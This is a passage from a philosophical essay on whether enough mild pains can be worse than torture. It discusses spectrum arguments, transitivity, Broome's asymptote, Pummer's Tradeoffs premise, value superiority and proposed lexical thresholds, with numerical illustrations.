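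The asymptote at 9.667 belongs to the boundary of one particular torture, and other pains have different asymptotes. In the same ranking, the asymptote is 9.33 for half a year at 10 and 4.67 for two years at 5. So 9.667 is not a threshold on the scale of pain, and someone who relies on an asymptote doesn't have to name an intensity at which pain turns into something of a different order, or explain why the change happens there.

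The ranking also has no jumps. Broome contrasts it with a lexical ranking, in which one value has absolute priority over another, as earlier letters do over later ones in alphabetical order. The smallest gain in the first value then places an outcome above every outcome without that gain, which many people find implausible. The philosopher James Griffin confused matters somewhat by using "discontinuity" for any case in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. For pain, a discontinuity in Griffin's sense is just the end judgment, and someone can accept it without believing in a jump.

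In the ranking above, the curve flattens as the pain lasts longer. A pain that has lasted two years needs about five more weeks to make up for a reduction of 0.01 in intensity. After 90 years it needs another 920 years, and after a century no amount of time is enough. One might object to this flattening, which Broome thinks is inevitable on any view. For pain, the reason is that a boundary sloping down in a straight line would eventually hit zero, and a long enough spell with no pain would then be as bad as the torture. The curve flattens even if badness is simply intensity multiplied by time. Two years at 10 are then as bad as 20 years at 1 or 200 years at 0.1. That curve levels off at zero, so it reaches every mild pain. Everyone who lets time make up for intensity gets a flattening curve, but they disagree about where it levels off.

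### How far to trust the judgment about slight steps

Some philosophers who saw the gap in Parfit's argument have tried to fill it with a stronger premise. They assume that some finite sequence of populations leads from the wonderful lives to the barely worthwhile ones, each population better than the one before. Broome calls this premise Sequential Substitution and observes that it is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion if "better than" is transitive. The premise implies the conclusion by transitivity, and the conclusion implies the premise because a single step from the wonderful lives to the barely worthwhile ones counts as a sequence.

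He thinks two separate thoughts make it attractive. The first is that a finite number of slight reductions can lead from the top to the bottom, and the second is that enough extra people can make up for any slight reduction. Each is true for some meaning of "slight", but perhaps not the same one. If a slight reduction is one below some fixed size, a finite number of them does reach the bottom, but one of them has to cross the asymptote, and no number of extra people can make up for it. If a slight reduction is one that enough extra people can make up for, the second thought is trivially true, but the reductions may never reach the bottom.

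The four claims at the start of the pain argument carry the same risk. "Slight" appears in both the finite chain and the trade-off premise, and the claims contradict each other only if it means the same thing in both.

Broome gives two reasons to distrust the intuition that any slight reduction will do. The first is that many people don't even accept Substitution, because they think adding people to the world is neither good nor bad. When economists assess a road-safety scheme, for example, they count the lives it saves but not the children the survivors will later have. This reason doesn't apply to pain, because hardly anybody thinks extra victims or extra years of suffering are neutral.

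His other reason does carry over. It concerns the order of the quantifiers, which Broome illustrates with a version of Zeno's paradox. Wherever an arrow is in its flight, it still has some small distance to cover, but that distance shrinks towards zero and the arrow arrives. It would never arrive if there were one small distance that it always had left, and the paradox comes from confusing these two claims. The defender of the chain swaps the quantifiers in the same way but draws the opposite conclusion, that the chain must reach the mild pain because there is always a further step. The steps may be shrinking, so the chain may never get there. Broome doubts that intuition can respond reliably to so subtle a difference.

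If he is right, Carlson's remark that the fixed-step claim is just as plausible as the varying-step claim is weak evidence for the fixed-step claim. People who don't notice the difference between two claims will find them equally plausible even if only one is true. Thomas, who credits Broome with alerting him to the problem, also doubts that intuition gives the stronger, fixed-step claim any support beyond what it gives the weaker one. The fixed-step claim also covers cases beyond those we can judge. In the ranking above, a reduction of 0.001 causes no trouble until the pain has lasted 999 years, so someone who has thought only about ordinary durations would never come across an exception.

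But the order of quantifiers matters only for general claims, and Rachels wrote out a particular series. A reader who accepts each of its 25 steps isn't generalising about slight reductions, and the series ends. If transitivity and the end judgment are both true, at least one of those steps must be mistaken. Suppose the steps are equal and lower the intensity from 10 to 0.25, or by 0.39 each. In the ranking above, B (100 years at 9.61) is worse than A (one year at 10), as Rachels says, but C (10,000 years at 9.22) is less bad than B. It is very hard to believe that 10,000 years of agony are less bad than 100 years of agony a few percent more intense.

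A different formula could move the failure to a later step, where it might be easier to accept, but couldn't remove it. So Temkin's fallback survives the Zeno objection, because it needs only the judgment that some sequence exists. Broome's equivalence doesn't make that judgment circular for Temkin, because half of the equivalence depends on transitivity, which Temkin denies.

### If pain comes in separate levels

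Carlson's point about human powers of discrimination affects whether the steps reach the mild pain. If there are only finitely many levels of pain, a chain that can always move to a lower level must eventually reach the mild pain, even on the varying-step premise.

Broome discusses this possibility in an appendix, because Arrhenius and Carlson pointed out to him that physicists haven't ruled out that time comes in discrete units. Pleasures and pains might then come in discrete amounts too, on an extremely small scale, and Parfit's argument would be valid after all. Yet it seems absurd that a discovery in quantum physics, far beyond any experiment now possible, could determine whether we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

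Broome replies that the discovery would make the argument valid but also make its premise doubtful. If the levels are separate, the boundary can follow nearly the same curve as before, but it eventually reaches a lowest level and stays there. From that point on, no increase in numbers makes up for a further reduction, so Substitution is false. Since the levels are so close together, this happens only for populations far larger than the world could ever hold. For practical purposes Substitution still holds, and the ethical conclusions are the same.

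Under the ranking of pains, if intensities come in units of size u, the chain gets stuck once the pain lasts about 1/u years. With units of 10⁻⁴⁰, that is about 10⁴⁰ years. Broome can call such numbers irrelevant to practice, but Rachels's series goes on to 10⁵⁰ years, so the premise would fail inside the thought experiment even if it failed nowhere else.

Carlson's levels are also far coarser than Broome's, because he means levels that people can tell apart. If the units are 0.1, the chain in the table stops at 9.8 after ten years, and if they are 0.01, it stops at 9.72 after 160. The exception then no longer involves astronomical durations. Someone who holds the end judgment has to say that ten years of one pain are worse than any length of the next mildest pain there is. This is the most useful of Carlson's replies. It doesn't prove the chain's conclusion, but it means the critic can't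 accept every trade-off and object only to the inference.

The guarantee that the steps reach the mild pain depends on there being finitely many levels of pain, and people's limited ability to tell pains apart doesn't establish that. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's account of the self-torturer, each dial setting fixes only the chance of each level of discomfort. Even if a person could feel only two levels, the chance of the worse one could vary continuously, and the expected pain would vary with it. Steps that lower this chance could therefore get smaller and smaller and never reach the mild pain, just as steps that lower intensity can.

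### Small steps and large crowds

Thomas's *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) challenges Small Steps, the assumption that a finite sequence of small reductions leads from any blissful life to any drab one. Arrhenius aims to prove that no ranking of populations satisfies a short list of compelling conditions, and Thomas points out that several of his theorems tacitly rely on Small Steps. He thinks that this assumption lacks the strong intuitive support of the other conditions, and that denying it is the simplest way to escape those theorems.

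To show that it can fail, he imagines that two things make a life good, love and money, and that any amount of love is worth more than any amount of money. If only differences in money alone count as small, enough extra people can make up for any small reduction, but no series of small reductions leads from a life with love to a life without it. The equivalent for pain would be an ingredient of torture that mild pains lack altogether and that no slight easing removes.

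Thomas doesn't want to rest the hopes of population ethics on this, and he gives an argument for Small Steps that he finds fairly convincing. In his example, a blissful life has a hundred years of intense pleasure and one neutral minute, while a drab life has one minute of the same pleasure and a hundred neutral years. If we replace the pleasure with neutral time a millisecond at a time, each reduction is surely small, and about three trillion of them lead from the blissful life to the drab one. The same method works for agony. One person suffers for a hundred years, then many people each suffer for a millisecond less, and so on until a vast crowd suffers for a minute each. These steps have a fixed size, so they do reach the end point. But everyone in the final crowd still suffers a minute of agony, which makes this end point less paradoxical than a crowd with hangnails.

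A footnote in the thesis helps to show where the Zeno objection is weak. Suppose that intensities vary like the real numbers, and that around each intensity there is some interval of differences that count as small. The intervals may differ in width, and some may be extremely narrow, but by the Heine–Borel theorem finitely many of them cover the whole range from torture to a mild pain, so a finite number of small steps crosses it. Steps that keep shrinking towards some level don't prevent this, because that level has an interval of its own. So the earlier chain that keeps halving its distance to 0.4 needn't stall. If differences between 0.39 and 0.41 are small enough to trade, it can step from 0.40625 to 0.395.

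If a difference counts as small whenever enough extra victims outweigh it, the chain can fail to reach the mild pain in only two ways. The first is that no step, however short, can cross a certain intensity, as in the earlier model with its weight of zero at 0.4. The second is that the size of the steps depends on how much pain there already is, as in the ranking with the asymptote. Only the second way avoids a threshold.

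When the extra quantity consists of victims, however, the second way conflicts with an assumption of the water chain, that one person's pain is no better or worse because of how many others are suffering. If the number of victims replaces the years in the formula, one victim at 10 has a badness of 10.5, and six victims at 9.66 have 10.52, which is worse. Two victims at 10 have 10.67, and no number of victims at 9.66 is as bad as that. But if six people at 9.66 are worse than one at 10, we can replace the first victim with six people and then the second victim with six more. Each replacement should make things worse, so twelve people at 9.66 should be worse than two at 10. The formula avoids this result only by making the effect of the second replacement depend on the first.

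The same reasoning applies to any ranking that treats victims independently. If some number of pains of a given intensity outweighs one torture, a million times that number outweighs a million tortures. The intensities that can outweigh torture therefore don't depend on how many people are tortured, so the asymptote is a fixed threshold.

Within one life, it isn't obvious that a year of pain must add the same badness whatever other years surround it, and Rachels himself refuses to calculate a pain's badness by multiplying its badness per minute by its length. So someone who compares two years of torture with a hangnail that lasts for millions of years can plausibly appeal to Broome's asymptote. When the comparison involves a crowd of people in hot water, only someone who thinks that a person's agony matters less when enough strangers are also in agony can appeal to it.

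Critics who reject that idea can still refuse the conclusion, but they face a problem that *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* describes for populations. Any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping transitivity and treating people independently implies either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or that a great many populations can't be ranked against each other.

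## The argument with steps that can be felt

Nothing in the trade-off premise concerns what sufferers notice. It requires only that enough extra victims, or enough extra time, outweigh a slight reduction in pain, and a reduction can be slight whether or not anyone feels it. So when Linch objected to a chain of imperceptible steps, Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* that not much hinges on the word. For the water chain, the premise then becomes:

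For any number of people in water at any temperature in the chain, some larger number of people in water one step cooler is worse.

This version doesn't mention pain, so it needs no scale of pain, and it covers both felt and unfelt steps. But a thermometer doesn't show how much relief each step brings, so we still have to think about the pain to judge whether the premise is true.

### Pummer's version

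Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the argument in terms of pain and stipulates that sufferers can feel every step. It has two premises besides transitivity:

- **Finite Spectrum.** A finite sequence of intensities leads from torture to a hangnail, and the difference between neighbours is always slight. "Slight" means just barely perceptible, and no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain at all.
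- **Tradeoffs.** If one intensity is slightly lower than another, then for any number of years at the higher intensity, some number of years at the lower one is worse.

Pummer keeps the meaning of "slight" the same in both premises, so the steps can't keep shrinking and never reach mild pain. By Tradeoffs, some number of years at the second intensity is worse than two years of torture. Suppose that number is 200. Then some number of years at the third intensity is worse than 200 years at the second, and so on. Tradeoffs has to hold for any number of years because each step starts from the number the previous step reached. If every step multiplies the time by 100, the tenth starts from 2 × 10¹⁸ years. The last step gives a number of years with a hangnail that, by transitivity, is worse than two years of torture.

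*Tradeoffs* doesn't fix the multiplier for duration. Temkin had claimed that doubling the duration was enough, but he invited doubters to make it three, five or ten times as long. Pummer also leaves the number open to accommodate such doubts.

Using steps that can be felt also blocks one reply to the argument. Someone who thinks that differences nobody can feel don't matter morally can agree that each outcome in a chain of unfelt steps is worse than the one before, because she regards it as the same pain for longer. This doesn't commit her to thinking that extra time ever outweighs a reduction in pain that can be felt. If the steps can be felt, accepting any of the comparisons does commit her to that.

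The two halves of Pummer's definition of "slight" may conflict, however. Suppose a hangnail has an intensity of 1 and torture 100, and the error in people's comparisons is a tenth of the intensity. The earlier noise model allowed the error to grow with the pain, and the laboratory thresholds are consistent with that. Near the top of the scale, people would then detect a reduction of about 9.5, nearly ten hangnails, in 75 percent of comparisons. They would detect a reduction of one hangnail in only 53 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

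The defender can't make every step both the size of a hangnail and noticeable. If every step is one hangnail in size, the chain has 99 steps, and people can't reliably feel those near the top. If every step is just noticeable, the chain has about 46 steps, and the first removes ten hangnails' worth of pain. Both chains reach the hangnail. The steps in the shorter chain shrink, but they still get there because each removes the same share of the remaining pain and the hangnail is well above zero.

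### How large should a step be?

An argument with this structure can be sound whatever the size of its steps. In the doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Distribution*, Pummer (2013) imagines a row of old men, the first aged exactly 90 and the last exactly 80, each one second younger than the man before him. Each man is older than the next, so the first is older than the last. The argument would be just as good with ten steps of a year as it is with about 316 million steps of a second.

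Pain differs from age because each step changes two things. The next pain is milder, which makes it better, but it also lasts longer, which makes it worse. The larger the drop in intensity, the more the extra duration has to outweigh. As Pummer observes, our intuitions about the steps seem much firmer when the pains differ very little in intensity and a great deal in duration.

That favours tiny steps. But a chain with few steps, such as twenty, has the advantage that a reader can consider every comparison. Nobody will consider 10,000 comparisons one by one, so anyone who accepts the water chain is generalising from a few, and there could be an exception among the rest.

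The numbers at the end of the chain also depend on the choice. If each step multiplies the number of victims or the duration by *m*, then *k* steps multiply it by *mᵏ*. The chain in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) starts with one year of excruciating agony and doubles the duration 25 times, so it ends with 2²⁵ years of something like a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite.

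The last column of the table shows how large the multiplier has to be if a torture is a trillion times as bad as the same length of mild pain and badness adds up. With *k* steps, the average multiplier must then exceed the *k*th root of a trillion.

| Chain | Steps | Multiplier | Final quantity | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cooled from 200 to 100 degrees by 0.01 at a time | 10,000 | 100 | 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ people | 1.003 |
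| Noticeable steps with a large multiplier | 20 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ people | 4 |
| Nebel's doublings | 25 | 2 | 33,554,432 years | 3 |
| A single leap | 1 | – | – | a trillion |

On these assumptions, a 0.3 percent increase in the number of victims at each step of the water chain would be enough, and the chain provides a hundredfold increase. Nebel's doublings end with only 33.5 million years, less than the trillion needed, so at least one doubling must fail to make things worse. Someone who accepts this needn't reject Tradeoffs, because multiplying by four at each step would end with about 10¹⁵ years, which is more than enough.

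In Bentham's Bulldog's other chain, the crushing weight falls by 0.0001 grams at each step, while the number of victims is multiplied by 100,000. If the first weight is 500 kilograms, there are five billion steps, and the final number of victims would have about 25 billion digits.

This arithmetic won't persuade someone who thinks that torture is infinitely worse than a hangnail, or that no finite ratio relates them. A finite number of finite multipliers always has a finite product, so on that view there is at least one step for which no finite multiplier is enough. Making the steps smaller doesn't remove the problem, but the smaller the step, the harder it is to believe that nothing could make up for it.

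The defender could also avoid the word "slight". Pummer considers a premise on which some finite sequence of intensities leads from torture to a hangnail, and any time at one intensity is outweighed by enough time at the next. The argument needs nothing more, but on its own this premise is less compelling than the two it replaces. Pummer thinks another set of steps supports it better than those two do. The first step replaces one of 100 days at intensity 10 with 1,000 days at 9.5. The next replaces another day at 10 with a still longer spell at 9.5, and so on until no days at 10 remain. That takes 100 steps for each level of intensity, or 2,000 for a chain that goes down 20 levels.

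Each of these steps spares the sufferer only one day of the worse pain, and after the early steps she still faces nearly all the others. A critic who rejects such a step has to say that sparing her that day is worth any number of days at 9.5. People who believe in a threshold between 10 and 9.5 do say this, so the new steps don't refute them, but the claim is harder to make about one day than about all 100.

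### Does a barely noticeable relief feel slight?

How often people detect a difference doesn't settle how much they care about it. A small easing of agony might be hard to detect and still matter a great deal to the person in agony.

We can test this by asking how long the milder pain would have to last before someone would refuse it. Suppose a woman faces a day of agony, and a doctor can make the pain one noticeable step milder if she endures it for longer. If she would refuse at some length of time, whether two days or ten years, then she thinks extra time can outweigh the relief. The trade-off fails for her only if she would accept the milder agony however long it lasted. Someone could value even a small relief very highly and still refuse ten years of the milder agony.

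Elif, commenting on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, thinks there are too few levels of pain for any step between them to be slight. Elif proposes five, each of which changes what the sufferer does. The lowest is background noise that never reaches awareness. The next three are discomfort that prompts small adjustments, pain that makes a person drop whatever isn't essential, and pain that puts survival ahead of reasoning. The highest is agony, in which the whole system breaks down. Elif doubts there could be more than about eight levels. When another commenter suggested a hundred, Elif replied that the shift from level 99 to level 100 would then feel stark and undeniable.

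That follows from Elif's definition of a level as a fundamental shift in priorities, but it doesn't follow for the smallest differences people can feel. Someone who picks the wrong pain in one comparison out of four can hardly find the difference stark. Even the 21 steps that Hardy and colleagues counted in heat pain are many more than Elif's five levels. Elif also accepts that pains within a level can be traded by ordinary arithmetic, so the disagreement is only about the boundaries between levels. If the change at a boundary feels stark, the defender will look for a finer series across it. If it is barely noticeable, Elif has to explain why it matters so much.

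### Can anyone judge numbers like these?

Most of the final quantities in the table are too large for us to picture, and Bentham's Bulldog uses this against the end judgment. People will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and a billion years of torture seems to us about as bad as a million. He suggests that if a billion dust specks seemed a thousand times as bad as a million, we might feel less sure that no number of them could be worse than a torture.

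Broome has a more exact complaint, which Pummer sets out in the dissertation. The end judgment is a claim about every number of hangnails. To reject it by intuition, we would need to imagine one number that is worse than the torture, and to accept it we would have to check every number, which no finite being can do.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that we can't imagine such numbers but argues that we don't need to. We can imagine a year of mild hangnail pain, and many people who each have that pain for a year. Two years of the worst torture seem worse than 4 years of hangnails, and worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. If our verdict would change at some number of years, we should become a little less confident as we approach it, but many of us don't. So we have reason to think that, if we could imagine any number of hangnails, the torture would still seem worse.

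But steady confidence is weak evidence here. If we compare a mountain with 4 specks of dust, then with 8, and so on up to 128, nobody becomes less sure that the mountain is bigger, yet enough specks would be bigger than the mountain. If hangnails became worse than the torture at Nebel's 33,554,432 years, 128 years would be 1/262,144 of that total. Pummer thinks some of us can picture the crowd in a stadium, but even 50,000 people with a year of hangnails each would make up less than 1/600 of it.

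Pummer also discusses an extrapolation in the other direction. Perhaps 10,000 one-minute hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, and so on. At that rate, about 1.2 million years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many of us lose confidence in these comparisons once the torture lasts for minutes, hours or days, long before the numbers become unimaginable.

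This is better evidence, because it comes from quantities we can grasp. A minute of torture would match 600,000 hangnail pains, only a little more than a year's worth. If that already seems doubtful, the doubt doesn't come from trouble grasping large numbers. But it may show only that a minute of torture is more than sixty times as bad as a second. Suppose the badness of torture grew with the square of its length. Two years of torture would then be outweighed by about 76 trillion years of hangnail pain, which is still a finite amount.

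In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) argues that the psychological evidence should not persuade us to distrust our intuitions about large numbers. He considers surveys in which people's willingness to pay barely rises with the number at stake, our weakening response as the number of deaths grows, the limits of the brain's basic sense of number, and our stronger reaction to single victims than to groups. Even apart from his argument, scope neglect may well make us underrate a billion hangnails compared with a million, but it doesn't follow that some number of hangnails would be as bad as the torture.

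Distrust of large numbers also casts doubt on some of the trade-offs, and the multiplier determines how many. Suppose we can grasp numbers up to about 50,000. In Nebel's version, the first 15 of the 25 steps stay within that range. In Rachels's main series, which multiplies the years by 100, only the first two steps do, and in the water chain only two of 10,000 do. A chain that multiplies the victims by 100,000 exceeds the range at the first step. A large multiplier makes each trade-off more attractive, but it does so with numbers that the defender has told us not to trust.

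If the extra quantity is victims, the defender has a good answer. Pummer notes that even sceptics about large numbers accept that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because this follows from the principle that more pains are worse. A step in the water chain can also rest on a principle. If victims count independently, as the chain already assumes, then comparing one person with 100 people in slightly cooler water settles every comparison at that temperature, so we never have to judge a case with more than 100 people. The end judgment has no similar support, because it concerns the whole crowd.

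This answer is less secure within a single life, because how much each year counts may depend on the others. A defender of Rachels's series has to assume that the judgment about 1 year and 100 years also holds for the last steps.

We can misjudge steps even when the numbers involved are small. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, Voorhoeve (2008) argues that when people compare Rachels and Temkin's pains, they ignore the feature on which the options are similar and choose by the other. He and Binmore gave the same explanation for the self-torturer. Voorhoeve concludes that we should be suspicious of people's preferences about Rachels and Temkin's pains, since they may result from bias.

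Felt steps reduce this worry but don't remove it. A relief that people would feel is harder to ignore than a difference of 0.01 degrees, so a considered verdict on twenty felt steps should count for more than a quick one on 10,000 unfelt steps. But a barely noticeable relief still looks small beside 100,000 times as many victims. One way to test whether people are weighing the relief is to ask them for the smallest increase in the number of victims that would make the step a change for the worse. People who are weighing it should name a larger increase when the relief is greater, while people who are ignoring it will say that any increase is enough.

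## Denying one step: thresholds of intensity and what they cost

Anyone who accepts both transitivity and the end judgment must believe that at least one step in the finite chain is false. Somewhere between the torture and the hangnail, there must be a pain such that, for some number of people suffering it, no number of people suffering a slightly milder pain would be worse. They don't need to know which pain it is, but they should be able to describe what such a step could be like.

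### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two ways in which quantity can fail to make up for quality. They write about goods, but the definitions work equally well for harms:

- **Strong superiority in badness.** A single instance of one harm is worse than any number of instances of the other.
- **Weak superiority in badness.** Some number of instances of one harm is worse than any number of instances of the other.

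Torture is strongly worse than hangnails if one torture is worse than any number of hangnails, and only weakly worse if it takes several tortures, such as ten, to be worse than any number of hangnails. The end judgment, that no number of hangnails is worse than one torture, amounts to the claim that torture is strongly worse. Taken literally, it allows a tie, but if a million hangnails were exactly as bad as the torture, a million and one would be worse, which the judgment rules out.

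Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that the critic can't avoid a weak break. If the first harm in a finite chain is strongly worse than the last, then some harm in the chain is at least weakly worse than the next. The proof assumes that "at least as bad as" is transitive and that, for any two groups of pains, either one is worse or they are equally bad.

1. Suppose that no harm in the chain is weakly worse than the next one down. Then, however many instances of a harm we take, some number of the next harm is at least as bad.
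2. Start with one torture. Some number of the second harm, say 50, is at least as bad.
3. Some number of the third harm, say 4,000, is at least as bad as those 50. Go on in the same way to the end of the chain.
4. The last group consists of mild pains. By transitivity, it is at least as bad as the torture.
5. But the torture is strongly worse than the mild pain, so no such group exists. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

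The result is the same if we start with ten tortures instead of one, so it also holds when the first harm is only weakly worse than the last. It holds whether or not badness adds up.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a critic who rejects the assumption that all groups of pains are comparable must still accept what they call minimal superiority. This means that for some pair of neighbouring pains, no number of the milder pains is worse than a certain number of the more intense ones, so the critic still has to deny the trade-off premise.

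### How bad does the break have to be?

One torture can outweigh any number of hangnails even if no pain in the chain outweighs any number of slightly milder ones, though many people expect otherwise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with a toy example of three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further object of the same type adds half as much as the one before. If these values measure badness, the totals are as follows.

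| Pain | One | Two | Three | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middling pain | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Mild pain | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One torture has a badness of 5 and mild pains never add up to more than 4, so one torture is worse than any number of mild pains. But three middling pains are worse than one torture, and three mild pains are worse than one middling pain, so no pain is strongly worse than its neighbour. Breaks between neighbours appear only when there are at least two of the worse pain. Two tortures are worse than any number of middling pains, and two middling pains are worse than any number of mild ones.

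Bentham's Bulldog wrote that a critic must find a single pain that outweighs any number of slightly milder ones. A reader, Raph, objected and linked to Vinding (2020), *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, which restates the result for harms. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* concedes Raph's point.

Like the ranking with the asymptote, the gentler break implies that the badness of a pain depends on what other pains there are. Three middling pains are worse than one torture, but six middling pains (5.9) are less bad than two tortures (7.5).

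Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, assumes that replacing part of any whole with something at least as good leaves the whole at least as good. The corresponding assumption for pains is that replacing one with something at least as bad never improves the group. Suppose that three tortures are worse than any number of slightly milder pains, but a thousand of the milder pains are at least as bad as one torture. If we replace the tortures one at a time with a thousand milder pains each, the resulting 3,000 pains are at least as bad as the three tortures, which contradicts the first supposition. The same argument works for other numbers, so weak superiority collapses into strong. If some number of tortures is worse than any number of the milder pains, then so is one torture. Karsten Klint Jensen had already proved this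 from a more demanding condition, and Cato shows that the weaker one is enough.

If the critic counts each person's pain independently, she must therefore say that at some point in the chain one pain is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Otherwise, she can settle for a weak break.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that some people will give up superiority, while others will conclude that weak superiority is a less dramatic relation than it sounds. They think the choice may depend on the subject. If a good life has several quite different ingredients, small losses might well lead to something incomparably worse. But they can see why someone would balk at the claim that enough pleasures of one intensity are better than any number of slightly fainter ones. The pain chain is like the pleasure case.

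### Candidates for the line

Justin Klocksiem draws a line between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". According to Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Klocksiem defends the line on the grounds that it fits how such experiences feel and avoids several implausible conclusions in value theory. Intensity rises smoothly across the line, so the faintest genuine pain is only a little more intense than the worst discomfort, but on this view no amount of discomfort outweighs it.

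With a low threshold like this, enough of a milder pain above it can still be worse than a more severe pain. If a moderate headache is genuine pain, then enough moderate headaches can be worse than torture. Someone who finds that as hard to believe as the same claim about hangnails needs a higher threshold, or several. Vinding mentions that one could add another between genuine pain and unbearable suffering.

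Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding put the threshold at suffering so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), Vinding finds this threshold attractive because it depends on the sufferer's state of mind rather than on a fixed temperature or length of time. That state varies with the stimulus, its duration and the person's constitution, so a pain of constant intensity might be bearable for an hour and unbearable after that.

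Bentham's Bulldog objects that whether a pain is bearable may also depend on trivial things, such as the colour of the light in the room. If so, changing the light could be worse than inflicting a barely bearable pain on a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) times as many people. A defender can reply that the colour matters only because it changes the suffering. However, the threshold would then depend on each person's endurance. If two people have equally intense pain and only one can bear it, enough mild headaches would outweigh that person's pain but not the other's.

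A third proposal sets a threshold for duration as well as intensity. As Vinding describes Jamie Mayerfeld's view, extreme suffering takes priority over mild suffering only if it lasts for a certain time. Enough stubbed toes might be at least as bad as a second of torment, but no number of them would be as bad as torment that lasted long enough.

Ibrahim Dagher's *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) asks how a barely noticed pinprick compares with a horrific torture. On his view, *bounded aggregation*, each further pain of a given intensity adds less badness than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling. The table above is a crude example. The ceiling for pinpricks lies below the badness of one torture. Dagher draws no line on the scale of intensity, and everything between the pinprick and the torture can vary smoothly.

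### A slight difference with unlimited weight

Pummer objects that all such views make badness *hypersensitive* to intensity. On these views, a slight reduction in intensity can outweigh any amount of extra time.

The critic can reach that position by saying that a slight reduction has unlimited power to offset extra time, which Pummer regards as fanaticism about slight differences. Or she can say that extra time eventually stops mattering much, as on a bounded view. Pummer challenges this second claim with an example from Caspar Hare. You choose between two deals that depend on a fair coin toss. In the first, heads means that you die at once and tails means that you suffer for *n* years and then die. In the second, heads means that you eat a candy bar and then die, and tails means that you suffer for many more years than *n*. If the extra suffering is long enough, the chance of a candy bar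 surely isn't worth it.

A bounded view can't guarantee this. Suppose that *d* years of the pain have a badness of 100 × *d*/(1 + *d*), and that the candy bar is worth 0.1. After 999 years the badness is 99.9, and extending the pain always adds less than 0.1. So the second deal is better even if tails brings a billion years of pain instead of 999.

Some philosophers would refuse the candy for another reason. Simon Knutsson finds it plausible that no good can counterbalance some bads, such as certain forms of torture. That would be reason enough to refuse when the pain is agony. But Pummer's example also works with the pain of a hangnail, and few people think that no pleasure could make up for slightly more of that.

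Dropping transitivity doesn't remove hypersensitivity. For each intensity in the chain, we can ask whether some number of years at that level would be worse than two years of torture. At the top the answer is yes, since three years of torture are worse than two. At the bottom, according to the end judgment, the answer is no. So the answer must change from yes to no between two neighbouring intensities (blurring the place of the change is a separate option, which belongs with the heap paradox). This argument doesn't use transitivity, because every comparison is with the same two years of torture.

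Rachels and Temkin therefore face a version of the problem they hoped to avoid. They accept that enough extra time makes up for a slight reduction in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains directly, but they must deny that it always does so when we compare each pain with the torture. Pummer finds it hard to see why time should matter so much in one comparison and so little in the other.

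Defenders of a threshold can answer the general charge of hypersensitivity. Vinding points out that almost everyone already accepts one break of this kind, at zero. If only felt experiences matter, then no number of perfectly neutral moments is as bad as one slightly unpleasant moment, although a neutral moment differs very little from a slightly unpleasant one.

The obvious objection is that neutral moments aren't bad at all, while pains just below Klocksiem's line are bad. Vinding replies that these pains may be at zero in another respect. If one brain circuit produces discomfort and a second produces genuine pain, then when the second begins to fire, its activity goes from nothing to something, just as discomfort did at the bottom of the scale. Vinding argues that it would be surprising if experiences produced by different circuits all lay on a single scale.

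That picture is coherent, and the most promising one for a threshold. But it implies that if one person's second circuit fires faintly for a moment, her pain outweighs that of any number of people whose first circuit is firing at full strength. This is believable only if the faint firing feels like something new and terrible. If it does, the step wasn't slight, and the defender should say that no chain of slight steps crosses the line; otherwise, the view remains hypersensitive to a slight difference.

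A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog argues by analogy that a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to the heat of a 10,000°C bolt of plasma. This is true of temperature, which is a feature of each drop, but heat is a total, and a trillion raindrops hold more of it than the bolt. Both sides agree that intensity is like temperature, so a million people with headaches do not have one enormous headache. They disagree about whether badness is like heat, and the analogy doesn't settle that.

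### Shortening the pain second by second

Bentham's Bulldog makes the threshold harder to defend by varying the duration of pain instead of its intensity. Suppose the threshold lies just below some intensity, and one person suffers at that intensity for ten minutes. Replacing her pain with 100,000 pains of the same intensity, each lasting 9 minutes and 59 seconds, would surely be worse. So would replacing each of those with 100,000 pains lasting 9 minutes and 58 seconds, and so on until every pain lasts one second. That takes 599 steps and ends with 10²⁹⁹⁵ pains.

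If each one-second pain is then replaced with ten minutes of very slightly less intense pain, the result is surely worse too, since the pain lasts 600 times as long. By transitivity, some number of ten-minute pains below the supposed threshold is worse than the original ten-minute pain above it, so there is no threshold there.

Someone who keeps the threshold must reject one of the replacements. She can reject the last one, but then she must accept that a single second of pain just above the threshold is worse than any number of ten-minute spells just below it. Klocksiem's threshold appears to have this consequence, if even a second of genuine pain outweighs any amount of discomfort. This consequence is harder to accept than the original claim about ten minutes, because it gives as much weight to a much shorter pain.

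Or she can reject one of the steps that shorten the pain, as Mayerfeld's view suggests. Suppose that three seconds of continuous torment outweigh any number of stubbed toes, but two seconds don't. Then enough stubbed toes are at least as bad as one two-second torment. If each victim counts independently, enough stubbed toes are also at least as bad as any given number of two-second torments. So no number of two-second torments can outweigh one three-second torment, because otherwise enough stubbed toes would outweigh it too. A realistic threshold would be longer than three seconds, but losing one second would still matter as much.

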